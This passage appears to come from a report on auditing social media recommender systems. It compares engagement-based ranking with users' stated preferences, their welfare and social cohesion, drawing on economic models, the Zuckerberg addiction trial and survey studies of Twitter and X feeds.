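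In the model, a user goes through a stream of items and has two ways of deciding whether to continue. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item just seen. System 2 looks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the user actually wants. System 1 is faster, so if an item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides. The researchers call p "moreishness", by analogy with a bowl of potato chips that a guest empties without meaning to.

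While the user's system 2 interest lasts, each item has an average value of v̄ to system 2. After each item, that interest continues with probability q, so it lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Viewing each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there and gains v̄ − W per item. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user continues for as long as system 1 keeps reacting. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and the user loses W on each. Adding the phases gives

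expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 anticipates all this. If expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose a user has v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and wants ten items per session. The platform tries increasingly moreish content and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
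|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | User stays away | User stays away | 0 | 0 |

Each increase in moreishness, p, up to 0.9 looks like a success in the platform's experiments, and then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with zero utility. The platform could also have reached 19 items by making its content interesting for longer. A user who wants 18 items and watches one unwanted item would have the same logged session length as the user at p = 0.9, but a utility of 17 instead of 1.

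For a fixed v̄, more engagement means less utility when the unwanted share of the additional items exceeds 1 − W/v̄. In the example this threshold is one half, because a wanted item adds 1 and an unwanted item subtracts 1. If wanted items were worth 4 each, more than three-quarters of the additional items would have to be unwanted for the user to lose out.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a more general result that allows the value per item to change. If the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises utility, the engagement-maximising content must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second case requires no impulsiveness, as when someone who needs to fix a tap gets a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Conversely, if no content is very moreish and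 all of it has about the same value, a platform that maximises engagement comes close to maximising utility.

Moreish content is sometimes also better. Suppose that v̄ rises in step with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. As sessions lengthen from 10 items to about 12, utility increases from 10 to about 14.7. Utility then falls, reaching zero when sessions are nearly 30 items long. An auditor who surveyed users before sessions reached about 12 items would find that engagement and welfare rose together, but would be wrong to expect this to continue.

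Researchers and platforms can also use the model to estimate the hidden quantities. Researchers can estimate the unwanted phase by asking people how long they wanted to stay and subtracting that from how long they stayed. A platform can insert breaks into the feed, since people who leave as soon as they get a break had probably lost interest already. It can also count both visitors and minutes. If sessions get longer while fewer people choose to come, the content has probably become more moreish.

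Kleinberg and colleagues leave out habit formation, so users' tastes in their model never adapt to the feed. They also make a moral choice when they equate welfare with system 2's preferences. Someone who thinks an hour of silly videos is good for a tired person, whatever the person had planned, would reject the utility formula even if it predicted behaviour perfectly.

### When engagement misses strong preferences

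Engagement can also miss value even when users choose well. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a user who returns repeatedly and sees two recommended items each time. The user picks the better one, or neither if something outside the app is more appealing. Popular items have a moderate value for everyone, say 1. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few. If one user in a hundred is an enthusiast, a niche item is worth 99 to that person, so that the average across all users is zero. Each choice also depends partly on the user's mood at the time.

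The platform counts only whether the user picks something. When it offers two popular items, the user picks one about 84 per cent of the time. Replacing one of them with a niche item raises the figure to almost 100 per cent for an enthusiast, but lowers it to about 76 per cent for everybody else. Besbes and colleagues prove that if enthusiasts are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows anyone a niche item, so it never identifies the enthusiasts.

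Their alternative starts by offering each user one item of each type. It drops the niche items once the user's choices suggest that they are less likely to be an enthusiast than at the start. When enthusiasts are very rare, the trial ends after one refusal, because an enthusiast would almost certainly have picked the niche item. For a platform that values the next visit at 99 per cent of the present one, engagement is 0.12 per cent lower than the maximum, and users' utility is 53.4 per cent higher. A platform that values only the present visit would lose 10.6 per cent of its engagement and raise utility by 29.3 per cent.

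The 53 per cent gain comes from an extreme case in which enthusiasts are vanishingly rare and their enjoyment is correspondingly enormous, so auditors should not expect it on a real platform. It also depends on adding up utility across people, so that one enthusiast's delight outweighs the mild annoyance of many others. In simulations with a wider range of tastes, engagement and utility diverged for some distributions but not for all.

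The model does identify a real blind spot, however, because a click counts the same whether the item was mildly pleasant or the best thing the user saw all month. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a hidden variable, which they infer from engagement signals for millions of Twitter users. As Besbes and colleagues point out, the method estimates whether somebody values an item but not how much. An auditor can check for the problem more simply by looking at how often the ranker offers people something different from what they usually see.

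### The argument that behaviour reveals preference

Defenders of engagement ranking make a serious case that people know their own lives better than an auditor does, and that what they do may be better evidence of what they want than a theory about their impulsive selves. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified about time spent on Instagram before a Los Angeles jury in February 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, claimed that social media had addicted her as a child. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that her lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable. *Zuckerberg on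 whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) quotes his basic assumption that "if something is valuable, people will use it more". When the lawyer asked whether doing something more could also reflect addiction, Zuckerberg said it could, but that he didn't think this applied to Instagram.

Zuckerberg assumes that people use a service more if it is valuable. Treating time spent as evidence of value requires the reverse inference, which is unsafe if anything besides value also increases use. The jury found against Meta and YouTube, and both companies had appealed by July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict concerned one plaintiff, so it cannot settle how well time spent indicates value for everyone else.

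In TechRepublic's *Zuckerberg Defends Instagram in Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, Zuckerberg makes a stronger, long-run version of the argument. He concedes that people may spend more time on something bad for them in the short term, but says they will eventually stop using it if they are unhappy. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues partly supports him, because its users stay away when they expect the platform to make them worse off. But the user at p = 0.9 keeps coming back for a utility of 1 when a different feed would have provided 10. Retention can show that people are better off with the platform than without it, but not that they are better off with this ranking than with another, which is usually what an auditor has to establish.

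Even the weaker conclusion requires that users can predict their own behaviour and are free to leave. Someone who opens the app each evening for ten minutes and always stays for an hour may be worse off after every visit and still return, because each time they expect to stop after ten minutes. A teenager whose classmates arrange everything on one app may dislike the feed but keep the account to avoid losing touch with friends.

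According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, the older tradition in welfare economics explicitly assumed that people's preferences are complete, consistent, unaffected by irrelevant features of the situation, and revealed in choice. An auditor can test some of these assumptions. If people watch the same videos for much longer with autoplay on than with it off, their behaviour depends on a setting that has little to do with what the videos are worth.

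Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are preferences revealed?*, identify five factors that make behaviour a less reliable guide to a person's interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Their evidence concerns savings and investment, but the list also fits scrolling at night well. The next video plays unless the user stops it, and the user enjoys watching tonight but is tired tomorrow. Both problems are much smaller when someone searches for a bicycle repair tutorial and watches it to the end. An auditor therefore has reason to trust a search or a deliberate subscription more than minutes of autoplayed video, even though a platform's logs record all of them as engagement.

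An audit can reject the simple version of revealed preference and still use behaviour as evidence. Beshears and colleagues propose several more careful ways to use it, such as looking at what people choose when they must make an active decision, or what they settle on after long experience. On a feed, this could mean making users choose between two rankings with no default, and asking again after they have used each for a month.

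Some evidence also supports the defence. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings raised consumer surplus substantially compared with a uniform bestseller list, though the gains were unevenly distributed. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people were willing to pay and what they paid, and economists normally estimate it from choices. That method is reasonable for a considered purchase, but applying it to a late-night feed would assume that choices reflect welfare, which is the point in dispute.

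*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines whether dissatisfied users can retrain their feeds by ignoring what they don't want. It uses an extension of Kleinberg and colleagues' model in which system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, but system 1 decides for how long. Steering the algorithm takes foresight, so the result depends on how much weight users give to future rewards. Users who care mainly about the next few minutes have little reason to give up an enjoyable video now for a better feed next month. A feed that accurately reflects somebody's past behaviour may therefore be one that the person would never have chosen.

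### Social cohesion as an effect on others

These difficulties all concern the user. Even if an auditor solved them and the platform ranked posts purely by v, each user's considered judgement of what a post is worth, the feed could damage the town. Many drivers might enjoy jokes about cyclists, stop scrolling when they mean to and regret nothing, while cyclists get less room on the road and more abuse. Economists call a side effect on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke, an externality.

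The selection formula also applies to effects on others. Let x be a post's effect on relations between groups, scaled to a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and let its correlation with v be −0.3, so that the posts people value more are on average slightly worse for others. A feed of the top 1 per cent of posts by v then has an average x of −0.3 × 2.665, or about −0.80, even though every user is getting what they value. If the correlation is +0.3, perhaps because people in this town value stories about neighbours helping one another, the same ranking improves relations by the same amount. An auditor cannot work out whether the correlation is positive or negative from better data on v alone.

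*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a recommender that must divide limited attention and screen space among four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and community well-being. Overall utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers optimise only the first two because community well-being is extremely hard to measure. If they start from a chronological or random feed, where diversity and well-being are high, overall utility rises at first and then falls. The best division gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. Optimising only revenue and engagement quality leads to about 7.1 for each and nothing for the other two, for a total of about 14. Because the initial gains are real, an auditor who looks only at the early results will approve of them.

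Effects on a community may also be hard to predict from what individuals like. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants saw songs by unknown artists ranked by earlier downloads. Early downloads led to more downloads, and different songs became hits in otherwise identical settings. A song's quality, measured in a control condition, poorly predicted its success.

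Lerman argues that rankers similarly amplify anger at other groups because it produces predictable reactions, and that users then write more of whatever gets a response. Lerman proposes this mechanism based on earlier studies, without a new test of whether ranking divides societies. If the mechanism is right, an auditor who studies one user at a time will miss part of the harm, because that user's feed depends on how other users have learned to write.

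Revealed preference is even less useful for judging social cohesion than for judging welfare. A driver who finds the feed unpleasant can leave, and the platform can at least count the departure. But a cyclist who deletes the app still meets the same drivers on the way to work. An auditor also can't infer from the drivers' satisfaction that they want the town to be like this. Each might prefer a town without the quarrel and still keep their own feed as it is, because changing one feed would hardly affect the quarrel.

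## Testing whether engagement matches what users say they want

To test whether a feed suits its users, an auditor can begin by asking them. The auditor collects the posts the ranker would show a person today and those a simpler rule would have shown them, then asks the person about every post in both sets. The method doesn't require the platform's help and takes about half an hour of each participant's time. It can support claims about what people see and how they experience it, but not about outcomes.

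### Setting up the comparison

A browser extension covers the screen while it copies the top of the participant's feed, so that the participant first sees the posts in the survey. Other software fetches the baseline posts, and the survey mixes the two sets in random order. The participant, a language model or both then label each post, for example as political or angry. The auditor subtracts each person's average answer for the baseline from their average for the ranked feed. This compares each person with themselves, so it doesn't matter that some people are harder to please than others.

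Skipping the baseline and only checking whether the posts people engage with most are also the ones they say they want could mislead. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes a workshop of 18 people representing seven large platforms, warns against a similar shortcut for quality scores. A ranker that rewards both engagement and quality will show a dull post only if its quality is high, and a low-quality post only if it is very engaging. Engagement and quality can therefore look opposed among the posts shown, even if they are unrelated in the whole pool.

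The usual baseline is a reverse-chronological feed, with the newest posts from accounts the person follows. It separates the ranker's contribution from the person's own choice of whom to follow, and on Twitter users could switch to it. But it isn't neutral. In 2020, moving users to chronological feeds raised the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues note that both platforms' usual rankers included quality measures, which the chronological feeds lacked. A ranked feed can therefore do well against this baseline because of its quality measures, and in that case the auditor would be wrong to credit engagement.

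A chronological feed contains no posts from strangers, whereas the ranked feed may contain many. If the ranked feed has angrier posts, the cause could be the order of posts or the posts from strangers. An auditor can isolate the effect of ordering by looking only at posts from followed accounts and checking which ones the ranker promotes.

The wording of the question matters as much as the baseline. In item-level surveys, which ask users about single posts, platforms have asked whether a post was worth the user's time, whether they want more like it, and whether it is good or bad for the world. A driver who laughs at a joke about cyclists might want more like it, doubt that it was worth the time, and think it bad for the world. An auditor who asks only whether the post was worth the user's time will learn about the driver's taste but nothing about how the joke affects cyclists.

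### Twitter in February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran the most complete test of this kind, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed, excluding advertisements. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds.

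Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) included the questionnaire in their preprint, which has the same title. For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel, from "not at all" to "extremely". If they considered the tweet political, they also placed it between far left and far right, said whether it expressed hostility towards the opposite side, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. The preference question was "When you use Twitter, do you want to be shown tweets like [this]?", and participants could answer yes, no or indifferent.

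People could take part up to four times. Participants gave consent 2,504 times, and 1,730 usable responses from 806 people remained after technical failures, dropouts and failed attention checks. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. They report each difference between the feeds in standard deviations (SD), dividing it by the standard deviation of people's average answers for the chronological feed.

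| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the side opposite the author's | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
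| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of these differences. Readers reported more of all four emotions with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform wants them to come back.

The effects are easier to judge in the original units. The share of tweets that expressed hostility to the other side was 8.5 per cent in the chronological feed and 11.6 per cent in the ranked one. This difference counts as 0.24 SD because the researchers first averaged each person's answers over a whole feed, and such averages vary much less than single tweets do. An effect of 0.24 SD on somebody's lasting opinion of the other party would be a far bigger change, so an auditor can't treat the two as equivalent.

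Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ranked feed, so engagement carries some information about what they want. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection. On a scale where "no" is −1 and "yes" is 1, political tweets averaged about 0.47 in the ranked feed and 0.52 in the chronological one. People wanted most of the political tweets they got from either feed, but the ranker's choices were somewhat worse than no ranking at all, which is a poor result for a system meant to select tweets.

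The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a large national survey. Fifty-three per cent were under 35, compared with 33 per cent in the survey, and 56 per cent called themselves Democrats, compared with 43 per cent. The main political effects held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately, except that left-leaning users did not feel significantly better about their own side. The researchers found the same pattern when they had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, which makes it less likely that readers' own politics produced it.

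### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also tested a remedy. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and built a new feed from the ten that person most wanted, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. It also did not differ significantly from the engagement feed in how it made readers feel about either side. In the town quarrel, a feed like this would remove cyclists' complaints about drivers from the drivers' feeds but keep the jokes about cyclists. This would serve each driver better without making the cyclists any better off.

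The bias towards readers' own side may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. The engagement ranker had picked about half of them, and civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and readers did not see more of their own side. The tie-breaking rule mattered because there were only three possible answers, so many tweets tied. Milli and colleagues also cite work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own ethnic group mostly on impulse, but still favour their own political side when they reflect.

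A platform could not build this feed as well as the researchers did, because it would have to predict users' answers, which the researchers already had. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' later answers, and several said that the same model's accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics. The benefits in the Twitter study are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what a platform would achieve.

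### Values and amplification on X in 2024

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people what matters to them in life instead of asking about each post. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A questionnaire measured how important each person considered 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values that posts expressed.

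The researchers looked only at posts from accounts each person followed, which avoids the confusion over strangers' posts. They estimated how the values in a post related to its chance of promotion into the "For You" feed. X's ranker favoured posts about what Schwartz calls conservation, which covers tradition, security and following rules. It demoted posts about self-transcendence, which includes caring for others and protecting the natural world.

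To compare the ranker with a person, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by their importance to the person and again by how much the ranker promoted them, then calculated the correlation between the two orders. Among four of the values, for example, the ranker promoted rule conformity most, followed by tradition, nature and caring. For these four, someone with the same order would have a correlation of 1 with the ranker, and someone with the reverse order, with caring first, would have a correlation of −1.

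Across all 19 values, the average correlation between people's values and the posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, but the correlation with what the ranker promoted was −0.15. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, and the ranker then picked posts from those accounts that tended slightly against those values.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
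|---|---|---|
| Values the ranker promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values the ranker promoted, replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values users thought it promoted | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Values in posts users liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts users reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts users replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The party gap was about as large in the replication, which was also preregistered. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero in both studies and changed sign, so the evidence for a mismatch is strong only for Democrats. Both groups thought the ranker suited them better than it did, so an auditor who had only asked users whether the feed reflected their values would have got too favourable an answer.

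Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they sometimes reply to argue. The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats more often reply to posts they object to, the ranker would learn to show them more such posts, and they would reply again. Stanford's article on the study, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, overstates the finding when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study found that users were less likely to like or repost such content.

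The evidence for the reply explanation is thin. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement, or about 65 replies if that share refers to the 961 labelled actions the researchers collected from 149 people. Li and Gao's simulation also gives reason for doubt, because a large cut in the reply weight, along with other changes, barely altered the order of posts. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment.

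A feed can also give users what they want without matching their values. A nurse may put caring first in life but use X for football and arguments about tax. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants came closer to stating what they wanted from the feed by choosing which values it should promote. The order of posts in the feeds they designed had no correlation with the order in their engagement feeds. A negative correlation would have been a stronger finding, but the result still means that engagement was no guide to that preference.

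### Clicks and coins

People also say they want quality news. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave young American adults one minute with a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and told them to react instinctively. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but had engaged with them no more than with unreliable ones.

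The final sample was only 20 people. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people about the gap between coins and clicks, so they turned away four others who didn't show one. An auditor therefore can't use the study to estimate how common the gap is. The threshold for a gap was also low. A person met it by engaging with a low-quality post and then giving that kind of content one coin or none. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so someone with no preference could easily have met the threshold.

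In interviews, the 20 participants built a news feed for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, from 15 posts. Their feeds resembled a feed sorted by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. They also included about as much from both political sides as the engagement feed, unlike the preferred tweets in the Twitter study. The task may explain this difference, because people may be more even-handed when they choose for a stranger, from a pool that researchers have balanced in advance, than when they choose for their own feeds.

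### The case for ranking by engagement

None of these studies tracked which feed people came back to, and engagement-based ranking does well on that test. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and that those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. A group that Twitter set up in 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. In the 2020 experiments, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months.

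The public figures mostly measure time and posts seen, which are forms of engagement. The evidence on retention itself comes largely from what platform staff reported at the workshop. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the comparison group had the platform's full ranker, which includes many other terms. Still, the reports came from more than one company and agreed with each other.

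In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, an interview published by Hendrix (2024), Jonathan Stray argued, much as Zuckerberg did, that people who keep returning to a product over the long run are getting something out of it. The same objection applies. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier research in which people also returned out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

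The workshop's second conclusion is more useful to an auditor because it weakens platforms' excuse that they must choose between their business and their users' wishes. Participants generally believed that adding quality scores to the ranker raises retention further, though the gain may take months to appear. They thought the same of item-level surveys, which five of the seven platforms already used, but there is no clear public evidence of the surveys' effect on retention. They also reported that deliberate actions, such as bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a long comment, predict retention better than quick ones.

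Platforms have known for years that what users engage with can differ from what they say they want. In 2018, Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". An internal Facebook analysis in 2020 found that users were less likely than average to consider the posts with the widest reach good for the world, and more likely to consider them bad for it. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares, and two other platforms told the workshop that they also used modified ranking for political and health content. These changes are consistent with the Twitter result, where the ranker did worse than the baseline only on political tweets. An auditor should therefore report political posts separately, since a small overall preference for the ranked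 feed can hide the problem.

### What people get wrong when asked

Some people give survey answers that reflect well on them. Few will tell a researcher that they want more insults in their feed, and the Twitter questionnaire asked about hostility and preference side by side. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure to look good by never labelling posts as low-quality or divisive and by having participants choose for an imaginary person. Each precaution gives the auditor less direct evidence of what people want for themselves.

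People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. In the Twitter study, nearly a third of the times someone agreed to take part, there was no usable response, and the sample excluded people unwilling to install a browser extension. Most users ignore surveys on the platforms themselves. User controls such as "see less like this" let people state preferences unprompted, but Stray put their use at 1 or 2 per cent of users. Surveys have an advantage over controls and clicks because a platform can show them to a random sample, whereas a small group of very active people produces much of the recorded engagement.

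When asked what they want, people may describe the person they would like to be. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on people's actual preferences with recommendations based on their ideal ones. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt the second kind was a better use of their time. They were also more willing to pay for the second service and to use it again, which suggests that their stated ideals were sincere. An auditor could therefore rank the same two feeds in opposite orders depending on whether the survey asks "did you enjoy this?" or "was this time well spent?" Auditors should choose the question before seeing the answers, and preferably ask both.

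People sometimes can't recognise the content they say they want. Two participants in Kim and colleagues' study wanted to build trustworthy, educational feeds but didn't know which news sources were reliable, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. Their ratings of single posts would have misrepresented their stated aim. For qualities such as accuracy, an auditor needs an outside rating of the source as well as the user's opinion.

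### A reaction to a tweet is not a lasting opinion

When participants in the Twitter study said that a tweet made them feel worse about the other political side, they were reporting an immediate reaction, and the question prompted them to look for one. That reaction may fade within hours or build up over thousands of tweets. Milli and colleagues cannot tell which from their data, because they took a single snapshot of each feed on each occasion and did not assign participants to use one feed or the other over time. They note that an experiment on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months detected no effect of the ranking on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

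A snapshot could also understate the ranker's influence. People follow accounts that the ranker has shown them, and authors write more of what it promotes, so over the years the ranker partly affects the chronological feed too. Subtracting that feed then removes part of the effect the auditor is trying to measure. Epstein and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness because it starts from the accounts that people already follow.

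Both studies also describe rankers that X has since changed. The published version now predicts many more kinds of engagement and gives replies less weight than the 2023 version did. After Epstein and colleagues' paper appeared in August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, publicly confirmed that the ranker had once favoured replies but said this was "no longer true" (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). He said the company had known that angry replies were causing people to see more posts of the kind that provoked them. In July it had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which he said cut such "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

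Bier had seen the internal data, and his account supports the idea that replies were part of the problem. But he gave no figures that an outsider could check, and he did not say how X defines ragebait or whether users prefer the new feed. An auditor could test whether users prefer it by repeating the 2023 survey on the current ranker, with the same questions and a new chronological baseline.

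## Measuring user welfare

Users' preference for one feed over another doesn't establish that it leaves them better off. To measure welfare, an auditor first has to define "better off", and there is no standard definition. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) found little consensus on how to define well-being. Studies of social media have used measures as different as self-esteem, life satisfaction, civic engagement and satisfaction with the product, which partly explains why their results conflict.

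### What welfare could mean

On the hedonic view, people are well off if they feel much pleasure and little pain. Economists more often equate welfare with satisfied preferences, and the more careful versions of this view count only informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they understood the consequences. Many psychologists rely on life satisfaction, a person's own judgment of their life as a whole. Public health researchers tend to look for specific harms, such as depression or lost sleep. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) takes this approach with "the product safety question" about adolescents' use of social media.

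The same change in ranking can be good, bad or neutral for a user, depending on how welfare is defined. Suppose a user spends an hour each evening on comedy clips, with a few videos about extreme dieting mixed in. A new ranking replaces half the comedy with guitar lessons, which she has long meant to take, and drops the diet videos. She loses some pleasure because she laughs less. She gains in terms of informed preferences if, on reflection, she would choose the lessons. Her satisfaction with her life, which depends mostly on her job and family, stays the same. Dropping the diet videos also removes one possible cause of an eating disorder.

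The Digital Services Act refers to "serious negative consequences" for well-being, which best fits the definition of welfare in terms of harm, so a compliance auditor may have little choice but to use that definition. But an audit that measures only harms would pass a harmless feed even if it bored every user.

Some philosophers also understand well-being as fulfilling one's capacities, which they call eudaimonic well-being. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) cites a review that found 45 versions of this idea and 63 measures of it. An auditor who used one of these measures would have to justify choosing it over the others.

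### Scales for satisfaction, mood and distress

Life-satisfaction scales ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". The answers reflect a person's whole situation, so the scales are poorly suited to detecting the effect of a change in the order of posts. The World Happiness Report finds that, among girls in the UK and Ireland, the difference in life satisfaction between those with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school is four times as large as the difference between light and heavy users of social media. These are correlations, but they suggest that even a large effect of social media would be hard to detect. A ranking change alters only what people see while using social media, and would probably take months to affect life satisfaction.

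*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) measured mood by asking people how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, with five possible answers from "never" to "all of the time". An auditor who uses these questions should wait at least four weeks after a ranking change before asking them, because earlier answers would also cover days under the old ranking.

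The three answers formed an index with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.79 among Facebook users and 0.78 among Instagram users. Alpha measures how well the answers to different questions agree, and 1 would mean perfect consistency. Reliability matters because random error widens the spread of answers, which shrinks any effect expressed in SD:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, a true effect of 0.10 SD would appear as about 0.089 SD on this index. On a single question with a reliability of 0.5, it would appear as 0.071 SD. Two instruments can therefore give different effect sizes even if the ranking affected both outcomes equally.

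Mood also changes with the news. In this study, which ran before the 2020 US election, the control groups' mood was about 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than at the start or in December. A platform that changed its ranking in September and surveyed users in November could have mistaken the election's effect on mood for an effect of the ranking, so mood scores need a comparison group.

Mental-health screens mainly measure distress. The Kessler-6 scale, for example, measures how often people feel nervous, hopeless, restless, worthless, or too sad to be cheered up, and how often they feel that everything is an effort. American health surveys have used it for years, so an auditor can compare a result with the national trend: among people aged 18 to 24, scores worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. But these screens don't measure pleasure, and someone who never feels hopeless can't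 improve on that item. Averages can also conceal serious harm. If a ranking worsens the scores of one user in 200 by 2 SD and doesn't affect anyone else, the average changes by only 0.01 SD. An auditor concerned about vulnerable users should also compare the share of people above a fixed level of distress.

Experience sampling prompts people on their phones several times a day to report how they feel at that moment and what they are doing, so they don't have to remember a whole month. A single answer is very noisy, but averaging 49 answers, seven a day for a week, removes much of the noise. The method can detect a change in mood within days.

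Experience sampling can also test each step in a proposed chain of harm. *Social Media Use and Emerging Adult Experiences of Platforms* describes a study by Faelens and colleagues in which university students' social media use was associated with comparing themselves to others, but did not necessarily trigger negative feelings. A researcher who measured only comparison might have assumed that negative feelings followed. The main weakness of experience sampling is missing answers, since people may ignore a prompt when they are busy or upset. If the platform sends prompts only within its app, the answers will show how people feel while scrolling but not how tired they are the next morning.

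### Remembered experiences and lost control

Instead of asking about mood in general, an auditor can ask what happened to people on a particular platform. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California has done this since March 2023. Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) describes a survey of 1,965 people, representative of the United States, whom it follows over time. For each platform they use, people say whether they have:

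- personally experienced something that affected them negatively
- learned something useful
- seen content they considered bad for the world
- felt meaningfully connected with a community or another person

The index covers benefits as well as harms, and people can probably recall a nasty message more reliably than they can average their mood over a month. But the question about the world concerns other people's welfare as much as the user's own.

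*How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* found that, when the survey began, one in three American adults reported a negative experience on at least one platform. The share fell significantly in the autumn of 2023 and then held steady. These figures don't show how much of the fall came from ranking, because moderation, the news and people's choice of platforms may also have changed.

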